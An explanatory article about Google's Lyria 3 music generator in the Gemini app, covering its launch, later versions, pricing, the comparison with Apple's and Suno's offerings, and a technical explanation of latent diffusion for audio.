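# Google's Lyria 3 and AI music generation in the Gemini app

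## What did Google launch in February 2026?

On 18 February 2026, Google added an AI music generator called Lyria 3 to the Gemini app, its AI assistant for the web and phones. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, built Lyria 3. It launched as a beta, a test version open to the public. Users could type a sentence about a birthday or a pet, or upload a photo or video, and get back a 30-second track with its own cover picture.

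Google raised the half-minute limit for paying Gemini subscribers in March 2026, when Lyria 3 Pro let them make songs of up to about three minutes, according to Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*. Lyria 3.5 reached the app on 4 September with a choice of short or long tracks, as McNeal reported in *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic* (2026). Google has kept other terms from February, such as requiring users to be at least 18 and supplying cover art with every track.

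### Google's earlier music models

Before Lyria existed, software could already answer a written request for music, though not always by generating new audio. Mubert, for example, matched the words of a request to tags and combined sounds that musicians and sound designers had made. A music generator, as the term is used here, learns patterns from a large body of recordings and uses those patterns to compute new audio.

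Google researchers described such a system in January 2023 in *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023). They trained the model on five million audio clips, about 280,000 hours of music. Given a phrase such as "a calming violin melody backed by a distorted guitar riff", it produced music that stayed coherent for several minutes. It could also play a hummed or whistled tune in another style. One difficulty was that few recordings come with a written description, and a few words can't fully describe a melody or the timbre of a voice. The team therefore used a second model, already trained to give a piece of music and its description similar numerical representations, so that MusicLM could learn from audio alone and still accept text from a user. In the team's tests, it did better than two other early systems, Mubert and Riffusion, on sound quality and on matching the description. The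 sound was mono, at 24,000 samples a second, a little over half the rate of a CD.

Google DeepMind announced the first Lyria model, in partnership with YouTube, on 16 November 2023 in *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023). Lyria 2 followed in May 2025. Its users had to supply their own lyrics, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Lyria 3 music generation model* (2026). YouTube used Lyria 2 for "Speech to Song", a tool that turns spoken dialogue into a musical soundtrack, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3*.

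### The terms of the launch

Two product managers, one from the Gemini app and one from Google DeepMind, announced Lyria 3 in *A new way to express yourself* (Yawili and Hamed Torres, 2026). Users can describe a genre, mood, memory or private joke, or upload photos or a video, and Gemini composes a 30-second track to match. The track can be instrumental or have vocals, with lyrics that the system writes. Nano Banana, Google's image model, makes the cover art.

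Users had to be signed in and aged 18 or over to use the feature. It worked in eight languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. Yawili and Hamed Torres promised to add more languages and improve quality in them, but gave no dates.

Google launched Lyria 3 in the desktop version of Gemini on 18 February and planned to add it to the mobile app over the next several days. SiliconANGLE reported that the mobile app came first, but Bloomberg's *Google Gemini, Apple Add Music-Focused Generative AI Features* (2026) and The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Lyria 3* match Google's account.

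The Decoder also noted that Google had not specified which countries would have access. But in a notice published the same day, *Create custom soundtracks with Lyria 3 in the Gemini app* (2026), Google told users of Workspace, its office software, that the feature was available globally. Employees with access to Gemini got the music tool automatically, unless an administrator had switched off the app or its generative features.

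Users could generate music for free up to a limit, and subscribers to Google's paid AI plans (Plus, Pro and Ultra) could make more. Yawili and Hamed Torres did not give the limits. *Google Integrates Lyria 3 Into Gemini for 30-Second AI Music*, from the aggregator Particle.news, put the free limit at 10 tracks a day and the paid limits at 20, 50 and 100. Those figures are secondhand and describe only the launch.

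### From a prompt to a shared song

Google's example was a request for "a comical R&B slow jam about a sock finding their match". To make this song on launch day, a user would have opened Gemini in a desktop browser, signed in, chosen "Create music" from the tools menu and typed the request.

The sentence specifies a genre, a mood and a subject. The system fills in nearly everything else that a songwriter and a producer would normally decide, including the words, the melody, the singer's voice and the instruments, and returns a finished track within seconds. In the process, Google's filters check the output against existing content, and the software hides a watermark called SynthID in the audio so that Google can later recognise the track as its own product. Nano Banana adds the cover. The user can then download the song or share a link to it.

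Users could ask for a particular tempo or singing style. They could also supply their own lyrics, according to Arab News' *Google launches AI music model in English, Arabic* (2026). Alternatively, they could give Gemini source material and leave the writing to it, as in Google's example of a set of photos of a dog, Duncan, on a hike in the woods. Another sample prompt asked for an Afrobeat track for the user's mother about childhood and her home-cooked plantains. None of these requests required musical terms beyond the name of a genre.

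### What Google claimed for the model

Yawili and Hamed Torres listed three improvements over earlier Lyria models: users no longer had to provide lyrics, they had more control over elements such as style, vocals and tempo, and the tracks could be more realistic and more musically complex.

Anyone who tried the app could confirm that it had the new automatic lyrics function. The claims about realism and complexity are matters of judgement, and Google supported them with a sample track, "Sweet Like Plantain", but offered no measurements or listening tests.

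The two managers wrote that the goal was to give people a fun way to express themselves, not to create "a musical masterpiece." The trade publication Music Business Worldwide read this as a pitch for casual use and pointed to Google's suggestions of custom birthday cards and a ballad from a pet's point of view. Google also suggested turning a "welcome to the team" email into a track or making instrumentals for class presentations.

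The app's 30-second tracks were long enough for a greeting or a joke but too short for most songs that a musician would release. The app also offered little to users who wanted to rework one part of a track by hand. SiliconANGLE contrasted it with Suno, a start-up that generates songs from prompts and gives paying customers a virtual audio workstation for editing them.

The short track length looks more like a product decision than a technical limit. MusicLM had produced clips of up to five minutes in 2023, though in plainer sound, and Google was offering its subscribers three-minute songs a month after the launch.

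### The Arabic beta

Arabic speakers got the feature in the same week, although Arabic is not on Google's list of eight languages. Google's Middle East and North Africa team separately announced a beta in Arabic for users around the world, in *Ramadan greetings, now customized using Lyria 3 & Nano Banana* (2026), dated 19 February. As in the main launch, tracks were 30 seconds long, and the feature came to the Gemini website first and to phones over the following days.

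The team adapted the examples to its audience. It replaced the plantains with a mother's dish of rice and beans, and Duncan the dog with Katkoot, a cat on a hike in the mountains. It also added a sample prompt for "an upbeat, modern Arabic fusion track for Ramadan".

Arab News reported the launch in English and Arabic on 18 February, a day before the date on Google's regional post. Its list also has eight languages, but it includes Arabic and leaves out German. Together, Google's two announcements cover nine languages in the first week, one of them under a separate beta label.

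The label is vague, as the regional team did not explain how the Arabic version differed from the others or name a dialect. Dialect matters more for a song than for most text, because spoken Arabic varies a good deal between countries and many popular singers perform in a dialect rather than the formal written language. The announcement establishes that Google offered Lyria 3 to Arabic speakers, but not how well the model sang in Arabic.

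### Dream Track

On the same day, Google began extending Lyria 3 to more YouTube creators through Dream Track, a tool that makes soundtracks for Shorts, YouTube's short videos. Dream Track began in November 2023 as an experiment with the first Lyria model. YouTube's *An early look at the possibilities* presented it as a test with a small group of artists and creators.

That first version, unlike anything in the Gemini app, used AI to imitate real singers' voices. Selected creators in the United States could use it to make soundtracks of up to 30 seconds. YouTube named nine artists who had agreed to take part, including John Legend, Charli XCX, Sia and T-Pain. By the following year, Google's programme note for ISMIR (2024), a research conference on music and computing, described Dream Track as a way to make instrumentals for Shorts and other videos.

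With Lyria 3, Dream Track could produce either a verse with lyrics or a backing track. Creators in the United States already had access, and Google said it was rolling the tool out to other, unnamed countries. The tool no longer offered the famous voices, and Music Business Worldwide noted that Lyria 3 generates original vocals and is not built around the likeness of particular artists.

### How many people it could reach, and how many songs they made

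Lyria 3 had a very large potential audience from its first day because it launched in the Gemini app. Two weeks earlier, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that Gemini had more than 750 million monthly users (Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*). That figure counts everyone who used the assistant for any purpose, including people who were under 18, whose employers had turned the feature off, or who spoke none of the supported languages. Many others presumably had no interest in generating music.

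On 29 April, Pichai (2026) said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Lyria 3 had generated more than 150 million songs in the ten weeks since it arrived in the Gemini app. That is a little over two million songs a day. The total is about one song for every five of the app's 750 million monthly users in February.

The number of people who made those songs could be far smaller than that ratio suggests, because Pichai counted songs, and someone who generated four versions of the same song added four to the total. The count also doesn't show how many songs people kept or shared. Pichai didn't say whether it included Dream Track soundtracks or the longer tracks that subscribers had been making with Lyria 3 Pro since March.

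By August 2026, Gemini was generating more than 150 million images a day, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). That is about as many as the songs users made in the first ten weeks of music generation. The app had more users by August, so the comparison is rough, but audience growth can't explain so wide a gap. Music was heavily used for a new feature but remained a small part of what people did with the app.

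Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and passed one billion in August. Google did not update its count of songs with either figure.

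## How did Google and Apple build AI music into their platforms?

In the seven months after the February launch, Google put Lyria into its video editor, its tools for software developers and a separate service for musicians. It then opened the newest version to all adult Gemini app users. Apple began testing an AI music feature the same week as Google's launch. That feature also starts from a typed sentence, but it returns a playlist of existing songs.

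### How Google spread Lyria

| Date (2026) | Version | Length | Where | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 February | Lyria 3 | 30 seconds | Gemini app, YouTube's Dream Track | Signed-in adults, free up to a limit; some YouTube creators |
| 24 February | Lyria 3 (preview) | Full songs | ProducerAI | Free and paying users worldwide |
| 25 March | Lyria 3 Pro | Up to 3 minutes | Gemini app, ProducerAI, Google Vids, Vertex AI, Gemini API | Paying subscribers in the Gemini app; ProducerAI users; businesses and developers |
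| 9 April | Lyria 3 Pro | Up to 3 minutes | Gemini app | AI Plus subscribers and more Workspace customers as well |
| 29 July | Lyria 3.5 | Adjustable | Flow Music (the new name for ProducerAI) | Flow Music users |
| 4 September | Lyria 3.5 | Short or long, up to 3 minutes | Gemini app, Gemini API, Google Vids | All adult Gemini users; paying developers |

Google's first step after the launch was to buy ProducerAI, whose users build songs by chatting with an AI agent. On 24 February, Google announced that ProducerAI was joining Google Labs, Google's division for experimental products. Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros had started it as Riffusion, an open-source hobby project that went viral in December 2022. A month later, Google's researchers compared MusicLM with it. The founders raised $4 million in 2023 and opened ProducerAI in July 2025 with their own music model, according to Music Business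 Worldwide's *Google acquires AI music platform*. Under Google, the service switched to a preview version of Lyria 3. Google DeepMind's *Lyria* now lists Martiros among that model's developers.

In *ProducerAI*, Elias Roman (2026), a senior director at Google Labs, described a user who starts by asking for "a lofi beat" and is soon adjusting the reverb and the bass. Roman also mentioned Spaces, a feature that lets musicians describe an instrument or effect in ordinary language and have the software build it. Other users can then share and alter it.

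By May the service had been renamed Google Flow Music, and Forsgren was managing it as a Google employee. In *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists*, Forsgren (2026) announced that Believe, a company that develops artists and distributes their music, would offer Flow Music to its own musicians and TuneCore's. A selected group would meet Google's product team every week.

Google introduced Lyria 3 Pro on 25 March in *Create longer musical tracks in Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026). The longer tracks had space for distinct sections, which a half-minute clip has little room for. Users could ask for an intro, a verse, a chorus or a bridge, the contrasting passage that often comes before the last chorus.

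Google added the new model to several products that week, including the Gemini app, the video-making app Google Vids, and Vertex AI, its cloud service for companies that build AI into their own products. Google suggested that a games company could use Vertex AI to generate soundtracks on demand. Other developers got access to Lyria 3 Pro through the Gemini API, which lets outside software send requests to Google's models.

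Google first offered the longer tracks in the Gemini app to paying customers, though it's unclear which ones. Android Authority reported in March that subscribers to AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan, could make 10 of them a day. But Google's *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026), dated 9 April, lists AI Plus among the plans that were only then getting access. It also lists nonprofits, more schools and smaller business plans.

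Google launched Lyria 3.5 on 29 July, only in Flow Music. Google (2026) promised better melodies, lyrics and singing, and easier control over a track's tempo and duration. The model reached the Gemini app about five weeks later. Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026) announced its release to all users worldwide at the same time, with no head start for subscribers in the app this time. The release included templates for background music and birthday songs, and a choice between vocal and instrumental styles.

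Developers received a slightly different set of models. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, Google withdrew its separate preview of a short-clip version of Lyria 3.5 on 4 September and directed developers to Lyria 3 Clip. A company that wants a 30-second clip through the API therefore still uses Lyria 3.

### Limits and prices

Google used to count its usage limits in songs. An older version of its help page lists the same daily limits for 30-second tracks that Particle.news reported at launch. For tracks of up to three minutes, Google allowed 5 a day without a subscription and 10, 20 or 100 a day on the three paid plans. So free users could make some full-length songs before Lyria 3.5 came to the app.

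On 17 May 2026, Google replaced those numbers with an allowance of computing power for adults. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. AI Plus subscribers get twice the free allowance, and AI Pro subscribers get four times as much as free users. AI Ultra comes in two versions, which cost $100 and $200 a month according to TechCabal's *Google’s new AI subscription plans explained*. They provide 5 and 20 times the Pro allowance, or 20 and 80 times the free allowance.

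Google doesn't say how many songs each of these allowances covers. Music, images, video and long research tasks all draw on the same allowance, so someone who generates many images may have little left for songs. Google warns that each of these tasks uses up the allowance faster than ordinary chat.

Prices for developers are easier to work out. Google listed Lyria 3 Clip at $0.04 for each 30-second track and Lyria 3 Pro at $0.08 for each full song in August, with no free tier for either. Lyria 3.5 also costs $0.08 a song, as Tech Dev Notes recorded in September. The arithmetic for 1,000 tracks is:

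- 1,000 full songs × $0.08 = $80
- 1,000 short clips × $0.04 = $40

A three-minute song costs twice as much as a clip and lasts six times as long, so each minute of music costs a third as much.

Google charges for each request, so a developer's bill depends on how many attempts they discard. *Lyria 3.5 で音楽を生成する*, the Japanese edition of Google's developer guide, recommends testing a prompt on the clip model before paying for a full song. Three trial clips for each song would raise the cost of 1,000 songs from $80 to $200. The trials are an imperfect guide because Google warns that the same prompt can give a different result each time, and the clips come from the older model.

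Flow Music is much cheaper per song for heavy users. rgb.ir's *Google Flow Music, formerly Riffusion* lists three paid plans at $6, $18 and $48 a month when billed yearly. The $6 plan comes with 3,000 credits, enough for roughly 600 songs, which works out to about $10 per 1,000 songs. The $48 plan works out to about $8 per 1,000.

Those rates assume the customer spends every credit. Monthly credits don't roll over, according to *FlowMusic API v1*, a third-party developer guide, so a subscriber to the $6 plan who makes 20 songs in a month pays 30 cents for each. The API avoids this waste and lets a company build music generation into its own product.

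Many Google customers already have Flow Music without buying it separately, because Google includes it in the AI Plus plan along with online storage and AI features in Gmail and Google Photos. According to rgb.ir, each of Google's AI plans includes the benefits of one of the three paid Flow Music plans.

### What Apple announced

Apple's feature, Playlist Playground, first appeared on 16 February 2026 in a test version of iOS 26.4, the iPhone's operating system. Users of Apple Music, the company's streaming service, type an idea, mood or feeling and get a list of 25 songs, as MacRumors' *Apple Music 'Playlist Playground' in iOS 26.4 Creates Playlists From Text Prompts* (2026) reported. Apple's sample prompts included "morning coffee music" and "disco songs that defined the 1970s". Users can also name artists or musical styles, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music’s iOS 26.4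 beta introduces AI-powered playlist tool*.

9to5Mac's *iOS 26.4 beta adds new ‘Playlist Playground’ AI feature for Apple Music* identified Playlist Playground as part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's brand for its AI features. Apple released iOS 26.4 to the public in late March, and iDrop News' *Apple Music Just Got a Huge AI Upgrade in iOS 26.4* covered the feature as one of the update's main additions. Its audience was narrower than Google's. According to Engadget's *How to use Apple's Playlist Playground to make AI-generated mixes*, users needed a US Apple Music subscription and had to set their language to English.

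Unlike Google's Lyria 3, Apple's Playlist Playground creates no new audio, though Bloomberg covered both companies' plans in a single February story about generative AI for music. According to AppleMagazine, Apple's tool interprets the prompt and searches the Apple Music catalogue for recordings that fit. It can also produce artwork and a description for the playlist.

Someone who wants music for a grandmother's 80th birthday can type the request into Apple Music and get 25 existing recordings. Apple Music pays rights holders for these streams as it does for any others, covering the copyrights in both the recording and the music and lyrics. The feature may affect which musicians get paid, since it picks the tracks, but it needs no new kind of licence to play them.

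When someone asks Gemini for a song with their grandmother's name in it, Gemini generates a new one, so no musician or songwriter earns a streaming royalty. Any money involved is a subscription fee to Google. Gemini also raises harder copyright questions than Apple's playlist tool, about the recordings Google used to train Lyria and whether a new song is too similar to an existing one. Apple's tool raises neither question about the music it plays.

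Apple's closest competitors here are other streaming services. RouteNote listed similar tools at Amazon Music and Spotify, and one called "AI Playlist" at YouTube, which Google owns. Google therefore offers tools for finding existing recordings as well as for making new ones. Apple's feature gives subscribers another reason to keep paying for a catalogue Apple has already licensed.

### Does bundling beat a stand-alone service?

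Suno is the obvious comparison for Google's approach. In March, The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro* called Suno the only other high-quality AI music generator on the market. Suno reported annual revenue of $200 million when it raised money in November 2025 at a valuation of $2.45 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide. Investors were betting that many people would seek out and pay for a service that only makes music.

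Google can reach people who wouldn't look for a music generator by putting "Create music" in the menu of an app with more than a billion monthly users. tbreak made the same point about the September release, noting that people can now generate music where they already ask questions and make images. Someone who wants one birthday song a year is unlikely to compare music generators, open an account and choose a plan, but they can try the idea in Gemini for free in about a minute.

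This argument is a good one for casual use, which Google had in mind at the launch. The 150 million songs from the first ten weeks suggest that plenty of people will try a music generator when an app offers them one. The number doesn't show how many would otherwise have used Suno and how many would never have made a song. Bundling probably makes the most difference to the second group.

People who make music seriously need to be able to revise it. A songwriter may like a verse but want a new chorus, or want the same melody with one line changed. Through the API, developers have a fair amount of control before Lyria 3.5 generates a song. They can supply lyrics, mark the verses and choruses, and specify that the drums should enter at 30 seconds. But according to Google's API documentation, users can't refine the result with further prompts. They have to generate another song, which may not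 include the verse they liked.

Roman made much the same criticism of one-prompt tools when he was promoting ProducerAI. He contrasted it with other AI music platforms, telling The Verge, as quoted by Music Business Worldwide, that it was not a tool where you "roll the slot machine" and something comes out, because "that's not how good music is made". The slot machine description also fits how most people would use the Gemini app, where they choose a genre, describe a song and see what they get.

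The shared allowance is another drawback for serious users. Someone who wants 40 versions of a chorus may use up the computing time they need for other work in Gemini. They also can't tell in advance whether the allowance will cover all 40. Flow Music's credits make such a project easier to plan.

Google also runs a second product, Flow Music, which lets users restyle an existing song, change its lyrics, replace or extend one section and add audio effects, according to *FlowMusic API v1*. These features bring it much closer to Suno and its editing workstation. When Lyria 3.5 appeared in Flow Music in July, Music Business Worldwide treated it as a direct challenge to Suno, under the headline *Watch out, Suno*.

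Flow Music loses part of the advantage of bundling because it has its own website, credits and controls to learn. Musicians must choose it much as they would choose Suno. Google can make that choice easier by including Flow Music in a subscription they already have, which could matter a good deal to an amateur who doesn't want another monthly bill. A producer who uses these tools every day would probably care more about the editing features and the sound, and would pay for whichever service was better.

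Suno's revenue is only a limited guide to who is ahead. The $200 million figure dates from three months before Lyria 3 appeared, so it shows that a stand-alone service could attract paying customers before Gemini offered a free rival. Google gave no user numbers for Flow Music when it renamed the service or when it launched Lyria 3.5 there.

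## How does Lyria 3 turn a prompt into a song?

Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), a short public summary called a model card, contains one sentence about how the model works: it uses "latent diffusion, applied to temporal audio latents". A latent is a compressed numerical version of a recording, from which software can rebuild the sound. Diffusion generates something by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Lyria 3 therefore starts with a latent of random noise, removes the noise guided by the prompt, and converts the result to audio. "Temporal" most likely means that the latents run in time order, each covering a short slice of the track.

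Google has published no equations for Lyria 3, but the general method is well documented. *Stable Audio Open* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes a music and sound model from Stability AI in enough detail to work through an example. The figures in the example are for that model, not Lyria 3.

### Compressing the sound

Digital audio is a long list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. At a sample rate of 44.1 kHz there are 44,100 of them a second, and stereo needs two channels. For a 30-second track, that makes:

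30 seconds × 44,100 samples × 2 channels = 2,646,000 numbers

The best-supported sample rate for Lyria 3 is 44.1 kHz, which Google's developer pages give in both *Generate music with Lyria 3*, which covers the clip model and Lyria 3 Pro, and *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*. The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Deepmind's Lyria 3* reports 48 kHz. That number may have come from the previous model, since Google Cloud's *Lyria 2* lists 48 kHz. Listeners wouldn't notice the difference, because a recording can hold frequencies up to half its sample rate, and half of 44,100 Hz is already above the limit of human hearing, about 20,000 Hz.

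A diffusion model could work on the 2.6 million samples directly, but it would spend much of its computing time on detail that nobody hears. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues made this argument about images in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Most of the data in a digital image records details too fine to see, yet a model that works on pixels has to process all of it at every step. The researchers instead trained one network to compress images and a second to generate images in the compressed form.

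The compressor is an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder turns a recording into a latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into sound. Training adjusts both so that the rebuilt sound is close to the original. The latent is much smaller than the recording, so the encoder can't keep everything, and training pushes it to keep what matters most to a listener.

Stable Audio Open's encoder produces about 21.5 latent frames for each second of audio, and each frame holds 64 numbers. The 30-second track shrinks to:

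21.5 frames × 30 seconds × 64 numbers ≈ 41,000 numbers

That is about one sixty-fourth of the original. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Stability AI model whose encoder makes only 10.76 frames a second but puts 256 numbers in each. The same track comes to about 83,000 numbers, twice as many as in the earlier model, but in half as many frames. The shorter sequence makes it practical to generate several minutes of music on an ordinary computer.

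In the *Stable Audio Open* paper, Evans and colleagues encoded and decoded real recordings with different audio compressors. Those with fewer frames per second generally reproduced the sound less accurately. The decoder therefore limits how good any generated track can sound, however well the rest of the system works.

### Learning to recognise the noise

Once the autoencoder is ready, developers leave it unchanged and train a second network, the one that does the generating. Training begins with the latent of a real recording, which the software spoils with a known amount of random noise. In the notation of Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, a mathematical tutorial, the noisy latent is:

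zₜ = √(ᾱₜ) · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

- z₀ is the clean latent, about 41,000 numbers in the example.
- t is the noise level, which runs from 1 (almost clean) to T (almost pure noise).
- zₜ is the noisy latent at level t.
- ε is random noise with as many numbers as the latent, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
- ᾱₜ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed in advance for each level, that sets how much of the music survives. It falls towards 0 as t rises.

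For example, if one number in the latent is 1.5, its random noise is −0.5 and ᾱₜ is 0.64, then the square roots of ᾱₜ and 1 − ᾱₜ are 0.8 and 0.6. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.9.

The network receives the noisy latent, the noise level and a text caption for the recording. From these it has to estimate the noise. Rombach and colleagues trained their text-to-image model to minimise this loss, a measure of how wrong the estimates are:

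L = E[ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖² ]

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise and c is the caption in numerical form. The double bars with the small 2 denote the sum of the squared errors over every number in the latent. E denotes the average over many recordings, noise levels and random draws. In the example, the true noise was −0.5, so an estimate of −0.3 adds 0.04 to the loss. Training changes the network little by little to lower the average.

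Predicting the noise is enough to recover the clean latent, because the first equation can be rearranged to calculate it from the noisy latent and the noise. The choice to predict the noise instead of the clean latent is therefore a practical one. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) reports that predicting the clean data gave worse results in early experiments.

Developers have since tried other targets. Stable Audio Open uses a variant of noise prediction. Stable Audio 3 uses flow matching, in which the network learns which way to move at each point on a path between noise and data. These methods are closely related. Maleki and Pourmoazemi show that a simple form of flow matching reproduces a standard diffusion sampler once the time steps are relabelled. Google's phrase "latent diffusion" could cover any of these methods, so Google may not have used exactly the loss above.

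### From noise to a finished track

To make a new song, the software has no recording to start from. It fills a latent with random numbers and runs the network on it repeatedly, going from level T down to level 1. Each step computes a slightly cleaner latent:

zₜ₋₁ = (1 / √(αₜ)) · (zₜ − (βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂) + σₜ · n

In this formula, αₜ applies to a single noise level, ᾱₜ is the product of all the α values up to level t, and βₜ is 1 − αₜ. The large bracket subtracts part of the estimated noise, and the factor in front restores the scale. The last term adds a little fresh noise, n, scaled by σₜ. Some samplers set σₜ to zero, which leaves the starting noise as the only source of randomness. The starting noise is probably why the same prompt can give a different song each time.

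The software works in small steps because early estimates are too unreliable for it to jump straight to the clean latent. In the example above, the network's estimate of the noise was off by 0.2. At that noise level, the error would put the clean value off by only 0.15. Near the start of generation, where ᾱₜ might be 0.01, the same error would put it off by about 2, more than the value itself. Small steps let the network correct its estimates as the latent gets clearer.

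Stable Audio Open takes 100 steps to generate a clip of up to 47 seconds. On an H100, a data-centre chip, it runs 20 steps a second, so a clip takes about five seconds. Stable Audio 3 needs far fewer steps because Evans and colleagues trained it further for that purpose. Its largest model can generate more than six minutes of audio in under two seconds on a newer chip. Lyria 3's speed in the Gemini app is therefore not unusual for latent diffusion, and it doesn't show how many steps Google uses.

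At the end, the decoder converts the clean latent to a sound wave in a single pass.

### How the prompt steers the result

In Stable Audio Open, a language model called T5 first turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The diffusion network uses them through cross-attention, which lets each part of the latent draw on the most relevant parts of the prompt. This happens at every step, so a phrase such as "R&B slow jam" can influence both the rough outline and the final detail.

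Developers often want the prompt to have a stronger effect than this training alone gives it. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a simple way to do it. During training they removed the label from some examples at random, so that a single network learned to estimate noise both with and without one. During generation, the software makes both estimates at each step and exaggerates the difference:

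ε̃ = ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + λ · [ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)]

Here ∅ is an empty prompt and λ is the guidance scale. The result, ε̃, replaces ε̂ in the generation step. With λ at 0 the prompt has no effect, and with λ at 1 the formula gives the ordinary estimate for that prompt. Stable Audio Open sets λ to 7, so if the network's estimate of a number is 0.30 without the prompt and 0.35 with it, the guided estimate is 0.30 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.65.

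Ho and Salimans tested the method on images and found that stronger guidance made individual pictures better but the set of pictures less varied. If music behaves the same way, strong guidance would make a slow jam more recognisable as one, but also more like the model's other slow jams. Google hasn't said whether Lyria 3 uses guidance, but it probably does, because the technique is common and another Google DeepMind music model uses it.

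### Captions, fine-tuning and feedback

The network can learn what "slow jam" means only if its training recordings come with text. Google DeepMind reports that it annotated Lyria 3's training audio with captions "at different levels of detail", but doesn't say who or what wrote them. The earlier MusicLM could learn from recordings without captions.

Varied captions suit the range of prompts people write, from "sad piano" to a full paragraph. Evans and colleagues similarly varied the captions for Stable Audio Open. They randomly selected from each recording's available information, such as its title, tags, genre, year and artist, and shuffled the order. The model learned to follow whichever details a user supplies.

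The model card also lists three kinds of training: conditional pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the three as successive phases.

Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the model trains on the full collection of audio. Google doesn't explain "conditional", but it may refer to labels that mark some examples as more desirable than others. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples chosen to show the behaviour they want.

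In reinforcement learning, people or a "critic" score tracks the model has generated, and training makes the model more likely to produce tracks like the high-scoring ones. The critic is presumably another model that has learned to give scores. This can teach the model things that the noise-prediction loss measures poorly, such as whether a listener can make out the words or whether the song fits the whole request.

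Google lists these later phases only among its measures against risk, next to dataset filtering and watermarking. It doesn't say in the card whether the human raters scored musical quality or whether the lyrics were offensive, so it's unclear whether these phases contributed to the more polished sound that Google claimed at launch.

### Where the lyrics come from

Developers who request a song from Lyria 3 receive its lyrics and structure as text along with the audio file, according to Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*. Google also writes that the model "reasons through musical structure", including where the intro, verses and chorus should go, before it generates any audio.

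Some kind of language model almost certainly plans the song and writes the lyrics first, because audio diffusion produces a latent that decodes to sound, not text. For the song about the lonely sock, the language model would turn one sentence into verses and a chorus, and the diffusion model would then generate a performance of them. This is an inference from Google's description. Google hasn't said whether the language model is Gemini or part of Lyria.

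The sung words also have to reach the diffusion network in some form. Stable Audio Open can't produce intelligible speech or singing, and Evans and colleagues attribute the speech problem to not having conditioned the model on spoken words. Lyria 3 must have some way of matching syllables to moments in the music, but Google hasn't described it.

Lyria 3 normally writes lyrics in the language of the prompt. A developer who wants French lyrics writes the request in French, and the model adapts its pronunciation to match.

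### How a photo becomes a song

Google's model card lists text as the only input to Lyria 3, yet the Gemini app accepts photos and videos. Developers can also send up to 10 images with a prompt. Most likely, Gemini writes a description of the picture, and Lyria receives only that description.

The Batch reports that the app works this way. Google has confirmed the same arrangement for one of its demonstration apps in *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model*. In that app, the Gemini 3 Flash model analyses a video and writes a prompt, which Lyria uses to compose an instrumental soundtrack. Google hasn't described the consumer app in the same terms, so exactly how it works is still partly an inference. Google's documentation doesn't explain the intermediate steps for images that developers send.

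If Gemini passes only text to the music model, a song can reflect only what Gemini puts into words. If someone uploads photos of a dog on a hike and Gemini mentions the woods but not the dog's red collar, the collar will appear in the lyrics only by luck. When a song doesn't fit the photo it was made from, the fault may therefore lie in Gemini's description rather than in the music model. Users can avoid this problem by typing the important details alongside the photo.

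### Making music two seconds at a time

MusicLM, Google's 2023 system, instead represented sound as audio tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, and used several language models to generate them in sequence, much as a chatbot generates text. Latents like Stable Audio's are continuous, meaning each number can take any value, and diffusion refines them all together.

Google DeepMind still uses tokens for music that people control while it plays. *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, 2025) introduced two such systems. Magenta RealTime is an open model that anyone can download and run, and Lyria RealTime is a more powerful version that runs on Google's servers.

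Magenta RealTime generates two seconds of music at a time, as follows:

1. The user supplies text, a sample of audio or a mixture. A model called MusicCoCa turns it into a numerical description of style. Users can blend styles by weight, for example half "techno" and half "flute".
2. The system looks back at the last ten seconds of its own output. To save time, it uses a coarse version with 1,000 tokens, plus 12 tokens for the style.
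3. A language model predicts the next two seconds, at 400 tokens a second, so 800 tokens in all.
4. SpectroStream, an audio compressor, converts those tokens to stereo sound at 48 kHz. The process then repeats for as long as the user wants.

On an H100 chip, the larger version of the model generates music 1.8 times faster than it plays, so playback can continue without pauses. Lyria RealTime has the same general design, with added controls for tempo, key, brightness and density, and for switching instruments on and off.

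Their short memory lets both systems generate music endlessly, but neither can refer directly to anything it played more than ten seconds ago. The Lyria Team acknowledged that ten seconds is enough for melodies and chord progressions, but that the models can't create longer song structures on their own. For example, a chorus can't return after a 40-second verse unless the user brings it back. Style changes also take at least two seconds to be heard.

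By contrast, a diffusion model like Stable Audio Open works on the entire clip at every step, so the beginning and end take shape together and can fit each other. The user hears nothing until the process ends and can't steer it while it runs. This approach suits the Gemini app, where people want a finished song from one request. Google hasn't said whether Lyria 3 Pro and Lyria 3.5 generate three minutes of music in one pass or join shorter pieces.

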